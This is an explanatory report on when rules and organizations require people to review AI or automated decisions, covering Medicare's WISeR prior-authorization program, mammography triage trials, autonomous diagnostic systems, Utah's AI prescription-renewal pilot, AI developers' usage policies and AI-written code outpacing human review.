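A patient can therefore go without an approval even though no clinician has considered whether the treatment is necessary. This is reasonable when the problem is a mistyped number, which a clerk can correct. It is more harmful if the clinic gives up on the request or the patient can't wait.

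The rule requires reviewers to be qualified but doesn't require them to have no financial stake in the decision, and the companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves. CMS says it audits the companies' decisions, pays inaccurate companies less and withholds payment for refusals overturned on appeal. However, a poor quality score reduces payments by only 5–10%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued CMS for records about the program.

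The appeal penalty also doesn't apply when a clinic decides not to perform a service. DLA Piper (2026) points out that an appeal is possible only after the clinic has performed the service and submitted a claim. A clinic that can't risk an unpaid bill won't perform the service, so there will be no claim to appeal and the company can keep its share of the savings.

EFF found that two of the companies together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them denied more than it approved. The totals don't show how many denials were wrong. If many clinics had been providing unnecessary care, as CMS suspected, a high denial rate would be the intended result.

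In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* that the notice launching WISeR substantially affects the rights of patients and providers, so CMS should have submitted it to Congress first. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the Senate declined in July to take up a repeal and that the program's current funding runs until 11 December.

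### Visas and tax returns

Canada's immigration department follows a similar rule for visitor visas. Its triage software can automatically approve an applicant's eligibility in routine cases, but it can't refuse an application or recommend a refusal. Eligibility concerns matters such as whether the applicant has enough money for the trip and is likely to leave afterwards. An officer still checks admissibility, which concerns security, criminal records and health, and makes the final decision on the visa. If the software doesn't approve eligibility, it sends the file to an officer, who decides both eligibility and admissibility.

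Under this arrangement, a mistaken automatic approval can let in a tourist who overstays, but the security check still takes place. A health insurer could divide its decisions the same way, with software confirming that a patient's plan covers an operation and a clinician considering whether the operation is safe.

Germany's Fiscal Code sets a similar rule for tax assessments. Tax offices may issue an assessment entirely by computer unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. A taxpayer can create such a reason by writing an explanation in a designated field of the return. Officials must examine the returns that the risk software selects, and they can select others themselves. Review depends on doubt about the return rather than on a refusal, so an automatic assessment may still go against the taxpayer. The Code also requires officials to examine a sufficient number of randomly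 chosen returns, so a person sees some that the software would have accepted. The US insurance rules above have no such requirement for approvals.

### Right and wrong answers

A hypothetical insurer requires clinicians to review refusals but not approvals. It receives 1,000 requests, of which 900 deserve approval and 100 don't. Its software approves 800 and sends the other 200 to clinicians.

| | Deserves approval (900) | Doesn't deserve approval (100) |
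|---|---|---|
| Software approves (800) | 780 right approvals, which nobody needs to review | 20 wrong approvals, which nobody reviews |
| Software would refuse (200) | 120 wrong refusals, which a clinician can stop | 80 right refusals, which a clinician confirms |

The clinicians read a fifth of the files and see 120 of the 140 errors. A random sample of 200 files would contain about 28 errors. The trigger works well here partly because the software is cautious about approving. If the insurer lowered the standard for approval to save clinicians' time, more errors would fall in the top row, which nobody reviews.

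Two reasons to review refusals are the risk to patients and the organization's legal liability. Wrongly refused patients may go without treatment or pay for it themselves, and unlike most wrongly approved patients, they have a reason to complain. They can also sue, as the Lokken estate did, although federal law limits their options. In July 2026 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a state-law suit over how UnitedHealth markets its Medicare Advantage plans (Hilton, 2026, *Appeals court tosses lawsuit accusing UnitedHealth of misleading seniors*).

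Insurers can be sued for wrongly approving claims as well as for refusing them, but the lawsuits over approvals come from whoever pays the bill. Emerson (2026), in *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth*, reports that six employers have accused UnitedHealth of improperly approving claims and charging undisclosed fees. These employers fund their workers' health plans themselves, so they pay for any claim the insurer approves but should have refused. Their accusations are also unproven.

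The table also weights all errors equally. If a wrong approval does more than six times as much harm as a wrong refusal, the 20 wrong approvals that the clinicians don't see do more harm than the 120 wrong refusals that they could stop.

### When the wrong approval is the dangerous error

CMS chose the WISeR services partly because they can hurt patients who don't need them, and it lists pain, bleeding and infection among the possible effects. By that reasoning, a wrong approval can be a safety problem, yet CMS wants software to approve as many requests as possible without a clinician. One argument for this design is that every request already reflects the judgment of a doctor who examined the patient, although CMS set up the program because it distrusts some of those judgments.

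About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, which handles requests in Ohio, told CMS that it would automatically approve all requests until its software was ready, according to records that EFF obtained. The rule on human review covers only refusals, so it would not have affected this plan. If CMS was right about the risk from unnecessary procedures, prior authorization would not have protected patients in Ohio from them during that time.

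Security screening, such as Canada's checks for explosives in air cargo, is a clearer case. Wrongly flagging a parcel leads to an unnecessary inspection and a late delivery, but an inspector who opens only flagged parcels will never find a bomb that was wrongly cleared, which could destroy an aircraft.

Random checks like those in German tax offices work well for common mistakes but poorly for rare ones. If one cleared shipment in a million contains a bomb, inspectors who open 1% of cleared shipments have a 1% chance of finding it. A better approach is to have the software flag far more shipments, even though almost all of them will be harmless, and screen the unflagged ones with a second method that doesn't rely on the same data.

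### Files that arrive already under suspicion

When software approves all the easy cases, a reviewer knows that it did not approve any of the files she receives, even if nobody has marked them as suspect. A Canadian visa officer may draw that conclusion because the software approves other files without sending them for an eligibility decision, even though it never recommends a refusal.

The conclusion is partly justified, because 40% of the invented insurer's flagged requests don't deserve approval, compared with 10% of all its requests. But a clinician who refused every flagged request would be wrong 60% of the time. A clinician may also count the same evidence twice. If the software flagged a request because the notes don't mention earlier physiotherapy, and she notices the same gap, she may treat the flag and the gap as separate reasons for doubt.

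Figures from Texas suggest that human review still changes many results. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine cites a *Washington Post* analysis that found 62% of WISeR requests in the state were approved at first and 84% after human review. If both percentages describe the same requests, reviewers approved 58% of those that had not passed initially (22 of every 38). The final rate was below the 92% that Medicare Advantage plans approve nationally, but those plans cover many other services, and CMS chose the WISeR services because it suspected misuse.

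An organization could test for the effect by mixing some files that the software would have approved with the flagged ones, without telling reviewers which are which. If reviewers refuse a noticeable share of the added files, the suspicion is probably influencing them. The test would also show whether the software's approvals are sound.

The selection can also affect some groups more than others. Canada's youth work tool, for example, sorted applicants partly by travel history, so first-time travellers may be more likely to face a skeptical officer, even if the officer applies the same standard to every file.

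### Delay as a refusal

Software approves requests in seconds, but a file that needs human review has to wait for a reviewer. Under WISeR, a company should typically answer within three days, or two in urgent cases. By 6 February, 459 cases in New Jersey were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, according to CMS letters that Hanson describes. A company whose reviewers fell behind by 20 cases a day would build up a backlog of that size in 23 days. EFF found one request that had gone unanswered for 83 days.

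*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) cites an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, where procedures that once took about two weeks to complete needed four to eight weeks just to be approved. Doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited. It also describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, who drove to his clinic for his usual spinal injection and learned there that he now needed approval. He had to come back about a month later and spent ten hours on the road in all.

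It is unclear how much of this delay came from human review. Ohio's online portal opened late, and Arizona's contractor had failed to send decision letters. Hanson also notes that the CMS letters don't establish that anyone lost medically necessary care. But a patient who waits eight weeks in pain is harmed even if the request is approved. Until a decision arrives, her doctor also has no refusal or explanation to respond to.

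California Legislature's *California SB 1120* (2024) addresses the problem by naming delay alongside denial. The law can't sensibly forbid every delay, because software that leaves a request for a physician also delays it. Instead, it sets a 72-hour limit for urgent decisions, or a shorter one if federal law requires it. CMS may need firmer limits if it expands WISeR. A 2025 planning document that EFF obtained includes cancer treatment and air ambulances as possible additions, and even three days could be too long for these.

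One remedy would be to treat a request as approved if nobody answers by the deadline. Under WISeR, this would give the companies a strong reason to employ enough clinicians, because they earn nothing when Medicare pays for a service. The same rule would be a poor one for air cargo, where an unexamined parcel should stay on the ground.

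## Clinical rules based on risk scores, confidence and track record

Some medical rules set how many clinicians review a case, and when, based on a score for that case or the software's past results on similar cases. By contrast, a rule that sends every refusal to a person ignores how confident the software was.

### One radiologist or two

In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (a breast X-ray), although only about 5 in 1,000 women screened are found to have cancer. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could pick out the scans that need a second radiologist. It randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

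In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans with low or intermediate scores went to one radiologist, and those with the highest score went to two. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the software also gave the radiologists decision support while they read.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The table combines them with the detection and workload figures from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

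| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 44.2% fewer | – |

An interval cancer is one that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The interval cancer rate is a better measure of the sorting rule than the detection rate, because a program can raise its detection rate by finding tumours that would never have caused harm. About 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other had interval cancers. A difference that small could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI-supported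 reading was not worse by more than a fixed margin, and it did.

False alarms didn't rise noticeably either. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, 1.5% of each group had a false alarm. Radiologists called back 2.2% of women in the AI group for further tests, compared with 2.0% in the other group.

The trial changed both how many radiologists read each scan and what they saw while reading it, so the extra cancers detected may be due more to the decision support than to the sorting. Because at least one radiologist read every scan, the results support using one reader instead of two for most women, but they don't support leaving scans unread by a radiologist.

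The evidence for that second step is weaker. In another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists, but radiologists also read every scan, so no woman relied on the software alone. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes an earlier study of Swedish records in which many women scored so low that radiologists could have skipped their scans without missing any of the cancers that radiologists had found.

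### When a review is worth its cost

The general rule behind these designs is to leave a case unreviewed when the expected harm from an unreviewed error is lower than the cost of the review:

**p × H < c**

Here *p* is the probability that the output contains an error a reviewer would catch, *H* is the harm if the error stands, and *c* is the cost of the review, in the same units as *H*. Dividing both sides by *H* gives the highest error rate an organization should leave unreviewed, *c* ÷ *H*. If a review costs €5 and an error does €2,000 of harm, the threshold is 0.25%, or one case in 400.

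In MASAI, the formula applies to the second reading, and *p* is the chance that the first radiologist misses a cancer that the second would find. *p* is likely highest among the scans with the highest scores, because those scans contain most of the cancers.

*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* estimated the effect of leaving some scans unread by applying an AI system to 13,896 past examinations. The sample contained far more cancers than ordinary screening would. If no radiologist had read the scans that the AI scored 1 to 5, 54% of the examinations would have gone unread. The program would have missed 15 of the 949 cancers that radiologists found at screening, and would have avoided 219 of 568 false alarms.

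In an ordinary program of 100,000 women with 600 cancers found at screening, this would mean about 58,000 unread scans and nine or ten missed cancers, so *p* is about 1 in 6,100. Reading these scans would cause false alarms in about 1% of cases if the program's overall rate is 1.5%, as in MASAI. If a reading costs €5 and a false alarm costs the woman and the clinic a combined €200, false alarms add €2 per scan and *c* is €7.

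With these figures, the break-even value of *H* is about €43,000. A health service that values the harm of a missed cancer at more than that should have someone read even the lowest-scoring scans. The harm depends on how much the tumour grows before someone finds it, and reasonable people will value that differently. A hospital that counted only the compensation it expected to pay would probably set *H* much lower and leave more scans unread.

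### When the score is wrong about itself

The formula needs a true probability, but software often supplies a confidence score instead. A score is well calibrated if it matches how often the software is right, so that about 1% of cases with 99% confidence are wrong. A poorly calibrated score can reverse the formula's recommendation.

In the earlier example, a review costs €5 and an error does €2,000 of harm. If a model reports 99.9% confidence in each of 10,000 cases, the expected harm appears to be €2 per case, which is less than the cost of a review, so the organization stops reviewing them. But if the true error rate is 1%, the expected harm is €20 per case. The organization saves €50,000 on reviews but lets through 100 errors that do €200,000 of harm, when it expected ten errors and €20,000 of harm.

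A score can also be right on average but badly wrong for some people. Suppose that 9,500 of those cases have an error rate of 0.1% and the other 500, perhaps patients with a rare condition, have a rate of 2%. The average is just under 0.2%, below the threshold of 0.25%, but each of the 500 patients faces an expected harm of €40, eight times the cost of a review.

MASAI depended less on calibration because it used the score mainly to rank scans. A score can put cases in the right order even if its stated probabilities are wrong. A hospital can measure the error rate in each band of scores on its own patients and use those rates to set the cutoff. It has to repeat the measurement when it buys new scanners or the developer updates the software, since either can change what a given score means.

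Missed cancers, like bombs in air cargo, are too rare for random checks to find many. A 5% sample of the 58,000 unread scans would contain half a missed cancer on average. A screening program learns more by checking which women later develop cancer, but this takes years. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its interval cancer results in January 2026.

### Systems that report without a clinician

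Regulators have nevertheless allowed a few systems to produce a medical result that no specialist checks. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to look for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. A nurse or assistant in an ordinary doctor's office photographs the patient's eyes. The software then recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months.

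The software is approved only for patients who are at least 22 and have diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and it checks only for retinopathy that is more than mild. Patients with symptoms such as persistent vision loss need an eye specialist instead. If the photographs are too poor, the software gives no result.

Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company, and colleagues tested the system on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. It detected about 87% of those with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared about 90% of those without it. Nearly a quarter of the patients had the disease, so among 1,000 similar people the system would miss about 30 cases and refer about 75 people unnecessarily.

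A miss rate of 13% is easier to defend in retinopathy screening than in an emergency department, because retinopathy usually develops over years, the next test is 12 months away, and many people with diabetes skip their eye examinations. Specialists see everyone the software refers and can correct the false alarms, but misses go uncorrected until the next test.

The company, Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the system's diagnosis if the clinic uses it as approved, and carries malpractice insurance. A policy the American Medical Association adopted in 2019 likewise says that developers of autonomous AI must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses. A clinic that tests a patient outside the approved group, or fails to pass on a referral, can't count on that protection from the company.

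ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report chest X-rays on its own when it classifies them as normal with high confidence. All other X-rays go to a radiologist.

In a 2023 study, Louis Plesner and colleagues tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. The system classed 10 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays as normal, a sensitivity of 99.1%, including one of the 617 with critical findings. It correctly classed only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, so radiologists would have had about 8% fewer reports to write.

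ChestLink would have issued 130 reports by itself, and 10 of them, or 1 in 13, were wrong. This error rate, rather than the 99.1%, describes the risk for patients whose X-rays no radiologist reads. It belongs in the formula as *p* if a radiologist would have caught the errors. The rate was high because most patients in the sample were ill. In a clinic that mainly X-rays healthy people, the same software would produce a much smaller share of wrong reports. The harm from a wrong report also varies, since many abnormalities on a chest X-ray need no treatment.

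European certification doesn't settle who pays for a missed tumour. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A patient can therefore claim against the manufacturer if a defect caused the injury, but one missed finding doesn't prove a defect, because these systems are expected to miss a few.

### Utah's prescription pilot

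Utah has tried a rule under which human review gradually decreases as the software builds a track record. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew some prescriptions for $4 through an AI service called Doctronic (Nonalgorithmic, *Who renews your prescription?*, 2026). The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against the company while it tests the service.

The patient proves her identity and photographs the prescription label or the pill bottle. The software compares the prescription with records from Surescripts, a network that shares prescription data. The patient then answers questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in her health. The software either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new medicine or change a dose, and the patient can ask for a doctor at any point.

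The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets three phases. The office and Doctronic signed the terms in October 2025.

| Phase | Cases | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
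| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) at the launch that doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine, but the signed agreement required only 250 patients in total. The state later changed the terms. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in it and the office has approved the move.

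The change is a clear improvement, but 250 cases is a small number. Even if doctors found no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.2% (a common statistical rule divides 3 by the number of cases to get the upper limit at 95% confidence). A class can also contain very different medicines. The original list put flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeat but can also cause dangerous rhythms, in the same class as common blood pressure tablets. That class could have passed after 250 renewals that were nearly all for blood pressure tablets, with hardly any for flecainide.

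Utah has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a headache medicine. The list of about 190 medicines never included controlled substances, and the company left out injectable drugs as a precaution. Fortune also reported that the list excludes drugs for pain management, but that description is too broad, because the agreement includes the painkillers ibuprofen and naproxen. It also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and wrongly renewing either could cause serious bleeding.

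### What the track record shows so far

The pilot was still in phase one after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

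That 97% is generous because a renewal counts as appropriate even if one of the two doctors objected. The doctors also worked for Doctronic and were checking recommendations the AI had already made. In experiments, clinicians often follow wrong AI advice, so the high agreement may partly reflect the reviewers' trust in the system.

The AI declined to renew in the remaining 28% of cases, and doctors considered 31% of those decisions too cautious. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That may help patients, but it would weaken the track record, because the earlier reviews tested a more cautious version. Under a rule of this kind, at least part of the count should restart after a significant change.

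Later figures are less favorable. Nonalgorithmic cites data, published by the radio station KUER in October, showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September. In 13 reviewed renewals, both doctors disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. If all 13 were among the completed requests, such disagreements occurred in more than 2% of them. Doctronic says that no patient has been harmed, which is compatible with these figures as long as doctors check renewals before they go out. With fewer than 600 completed renewals, at most two groups of medicines could have reached 250.

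Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started, and in April it wrote to ask the state to suspend the program (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the state refused partly because doctors were still reviewing every renewal. That reason applies to phase one, but the board was mostly worried about what would come next.

The strongest medical objection is that the software may not have patients' test results or doctors' notes. Jaiswal and colleagues, in a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found no public evidence that it does. Some medicines on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require regular blood tests. The software asks patients whether they have had their tests, but a patient may not remember or may not know that a result was abnormal. The software would then be confident in a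 wrong decision, and a rule that sends uncertain cases to a doctor would miss it.

The state replies that ordinary renewals are not very careful either. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says that a covering clinician often approves requests from a queue with little review of recent tests, though it concedes that precise national data are limited. If so, the relevant comparison is with a hurried clinician, but that clinician can usually open the patient's file, even if she often doesn't.

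### Who answers for a wrong renewal

Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the AI, and Oskowitz told IT Brief UK that "we will take the risk." Utah requires companies in its prescription pilots to have such insurance or insure themselves. Every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, and patients keep their right to sue.

Naming a doctor as the prescriber adds less accountability than it seems to. In its published answers, the state says that licensing standards for the responsible professionals remain unchanged. But under the 2025 agreement, the licensing division won't enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a Doctronic doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the AI, as long as the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. A patient could still sue the doctor.

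Patients may also find it hard to sue. Jaiswal and colleagues reported in August that Doctronic's terms of service capped damages, required individual arbitration and denied that any doctor–patient relationship existed. The terms also freed the company from the usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. She would need that record to prove what she had told the software. Utah now says that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and slides from the State of Utah list clearer liability terms and better record-keeping among the changes to the pilot.

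Utah's newer pilots have stricter conditions. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state is extending the program to acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. Nolla Health's acne system may prescribe new medicines, but only creams and similar skin treatments. At first, two independent doctors must approve every prescription. The company can apply for lighter review only after the doctors and the AI agree in at least 95% of cases and the software has missed none of its mandatory stops across hundreds of cases.

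Under the newer rules, the company must also notify the state within 24 hours of a severe adverse event or a critical system failure and return to full review by doctors. The Doctronic agreement let the state end the pilot at any time but set no such automatic trigger. Without one, a system that has qualified for less review keeps that status until someone notices a problem and decides to act.

### The FDA's test for decision support

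The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). For software that advises clinicians, a federal law of 2016 sets out when the agency has no authority at all. The software escapes regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
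2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

Transpara, LumineticsCore and ChestLink all fail the first condition because they analyse images. A program that suggests an antibiotic could pass if it shows the doctor which test results, allergies and guidelines led to the suggestion, but it fails the fourth condition if it gives only the name of the drug. The FDA's guidance also recommends that developers explain in plain language how the algorithm works, which data it needs and how they validated it. Software for emergencies has trouble passing because a doctor with seconds to act has no time to review the basis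 for a suggestion.

In January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these conditions. The old version called for software to offer a list of options, and treated a program that gave one specific recommendation as a device. Under the new version, the agency doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This removes an incentive to pad the list with treatments no doctor would choose.

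It also makes the fourth condition more important, because a doctor who sees one option instead of three can accept it without comparing alternatives. The test is whether a clinician *can* review the basis for a recommendation. It doesn't require her to do so, or her hospital to give her the time, yet the software may reach patients without any FDA review because the law is based on the assumption that she will check it.

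### A hospital's own rule

Hospitals therefore have to set some of these rules themselves. When UC San Diego Health began using AI to draft replies to patients' messages in 2023, it required a clinician to review every draft. Doctors could edit the draft or start with a blank page, but the software had no button for sending a draft unread. Replies based on a draft included a statement that AI had helped write them and that a named clinician had reviewed them.

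The hospital decided what needed review by the kind of output, without using a score or track record, so a reply about parking needed the same review as one about chest pain. That made the rule easy to follow but time-consuming. Ming Tai-Seale and colleagues found that doctors with access to the drafts spent about 22% longer reading messages, with no significant change in the time they spent replying. Under the formula above, the hospital could probably have let the software answer parking questions by itself, but it would first have needed a reliable way to distinguish them from messages that ask about parking and mention chest pain in the last line.

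## How companies set their own review thresholds

Most companies work the way the hospital does with draft messages, because many AI outputs fall under no law on human review. No statute governs whether a person must check a €40 refund or a change to a warehouse program, so the company decides, within limits that its AI supplier sets by contract.

### What AI developers require of their customers

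OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The clause covers any step that materially affects a person's rights, safety, access to essential services or other consequential interests. A year earlier it covered "high-stakes decisions". The new wording adds transactions and submissions, which matters for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. For example, an agent that files a benefits claim with the wrong income can cause the claimant to lose the benefit without deciding anything about her.

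Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" a high-risk recommendation before anyone acts on it or passes it on as advice. The reviewer must have the training or experience to evaluate the output, a licence if the law requires one for that work, and the authority to change the recommendation. The reviewer remains responsible for the result, and the person affected must be told that AI was involved.

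Google and Microsoft have similar clauses. The table gives Google's clause as revised in December 2024 and Microsoft's from the 2025 version of its code of conduct for AI services.

| Developer | What a person must review or oversee | Areas |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High-stakes actions | Critical infrastructure, education, housing, employment, finance and credit, insurance, legal, medical, essential government services, product safety components, national security and law enforcement, migration |
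| Anthropic | Recommendations about an individual | Legal, medical, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, healthcare access, public benefits, legal status and adjudication |
| Google | Automated decisions that materially harm someone's rights | Employment, healthcare, finance, legal, housing, insurance and social welfare, as examples |
| Microsoft | Decisions with consequential effects on a person | No list of sectors; covers legal and financial position, life and job opportunities, human rights, and physical or psychological injury |

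The customer has to supply the reviewer in all four cases. The customer can be a bank with a compliance department or one person at home, since OpenAI also tells ChatGPT agent users not to automate decisions in sensitive domains without human involvement.

Some of these contracts cover decisions that the EU's general rules don't cover. Under Anthropic's policy, for example, a landlord who uses its model to rank rental applications must review the ranking properly and tell applicants about the AI. The policy also applies to pricing any kind of insurance, including car insurance.

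Anthropic's current policy is also broader than its August 2025 version, which applied the high-risk requirements only to outputs that consumers would see. The requirements now apply to anyone who uses the model for a high-risk recommendation, so an employer can't avoid them by keeping a candidate's score internal.

Anthropic allows some favorable decisions to be made without a person checking them first. Where the law allows it, software may pay an insurance claim, approve care that a clinician has ordered, or grant a public benefit. Partial approvals don't qualify. A person must also review loans and job offers, even when the decision is favorable. This makes some sense for loans, because a borrower who can't afford the repayments may be worse off with the money.

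For machines that could injure someone, the policy requires supervision instead of approval, because approving each movement of a robot arm, for example, would be impractical. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, and limits on speed, force or dose must work independently of the model.

Enforcement is the weak point. Anthropic monitors for violations and can suspend accounts, and OpenAI can withdraw access. But a developer generally sees only what a customer sends to the model and what comes back. If a recruiter asks for a ranking of 80 candidates, the developer can't tell from the exchange whether she read the applications afterwards.

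### Money, reversibility and volume

Within these limits, companies sort their decisions by their own criteria. Workday, the personnel software supplier in the Mobley case, publishes a scheme with three levels. Software can largely handle high-volume, low-impact tasks if the rules are clear and errors are reversible. Where judgement or context matters, a person reviews and approves the AI's proposal. People make the decisions that have a material legal, financial, ethical or personal impact, and AI is only one input.

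Some of Workday's examples depend on whether anyone outside the company will see the result. AI may draft a communication but not send it. In finance, AI may flag unusual expenses, but a person should decide on exceptions to policy and on "large capital allocations". Workday doesn't give an amount, so each customer has to decide what counts as large.

The table shows how an invented online shop might turn the usual criteria into rules, and which mistakes each rule would let through.

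| Criterion | The shop's rule | A mistake it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Money at stake | A person decides refunds above €200 | A wrongly refused €40 refund |
| Reversibility | A person confirms before the shop deletes an account | A refusal the shop could reverse, but that nobody asks it to |
| External visibility | A person approves public replies | An internal note that wrongly labels a customer a fraudster |
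| Volume | Software handles the commonest requests | A small error repeated thousands of times |
| Complaint | A person looks when a customer disputes the answer | An error that the customer doesn't notice |
| Model confidence | A person takes over below a set score | A confident mistake |

Suppose the shop receives 20,000 refund requests a month. A person reviews the 500 requests above €200, which average €400. Software decides the other 19,500, which average €40. If the software would wrongly refuse 1% of each group, review can prevent five large errors worth €2,000 in total. The 195 customers wrongly refused smaller refunds would still lose €7,800 in total.

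The rule may still be sensible. Reviewing a large request prevents €4 of loss on average, and reviewing a small one prevents €0.40, so a shop that spends €2 on each review should check only the large ones. But it should also make complaining easy, because requests below the threshold account for 80% of the money customers wrongly lose. If the shop chose €200 based on what a mistaken payout would cost it, it didn't consider the customer's loss.

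A company's published principle can also differ from what it has told other audiences. The insurer Lemonade told investors in 2020 that its claims bot resolved about a third of claims, "paying the claimant or declining the claim without human intervention". In 2021, after criticism of how it analysed videos from claimants, Lemonade said that it never let AI reject claims. The statements could both be true if the bot's automatic refusals applied fixed rules, such as refusing a claim when the premium is unpaid. A customer couldn't tell from either statement which refusals a person had checked.

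### Meta's product reviews and platform moderation

Meta uses novelty as a criterion for deciding which changes to its own products need human review. Its staff used to review most new features for risks to privacy, children and public safety before launch. In May 2025 the US broadcaster NPR reported that, according to internal documents, Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. The product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an immediate decision listing the risks and the conditions for launch.

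Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and keeping human experts for novel and complex issues. According to the documents NPR saw, it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Such risks can be serious even when they are not novel. The new process has the same weakness as Canada's questionnaire, because the people who want to launch the product answer the questions.

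Social media platforms also automate decisions about individual posts, which are far more numerous. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms record their moderation decisions in a public database and state whether they automated the detection and the decision. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci analysed the 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days. At that rate, spending 30 seconds on each decision would take about 5,900 moderators working 150 hours a month.

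The researchers found large differences between platforms and many inconsistent records, most of all from X, so a single figure for the share of fully automated decisions would be misleading. The act allows a platform to remove a post automatically, but if the user complains, qualified staff must supervise the platform's answer, which can't rely solely on automation. The user gets human review only by asking for it, like the borrower who had to write to her bank.

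### When AI writes the code

Software companies had a strong habit of human review before AI arrived. A developer proposes a change in a pull request, a colleague reads it, and the company merges it into the shared code. Developers can now write code much faster with AI, but mostly the same people still have to review it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers estimated AI's effect on output by comparing the change in each developer's pull requests after adopting AI tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same.

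The company reached its target in the tenth month. By the end, it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Total volume had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
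| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |

These percentages understate the change because the total tripled. If the review figures start from the same period as the volume figure, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. People also reviewed more than twice as many as before. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month while approving roughly twice as many without comment.

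A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and had nothing to add. But the median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so reviewers had more to read in each one.

The company doesn't seem to have used AI authorship to decide which changes needed human review. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, AI-labeled ones were no less likely to get a human review, and they took about 20% longer to merge after the first one. Human review declined because the volume of pull requests outgrew the staff, and late in the study the company began letting some changes through on AI review and automatic approval.

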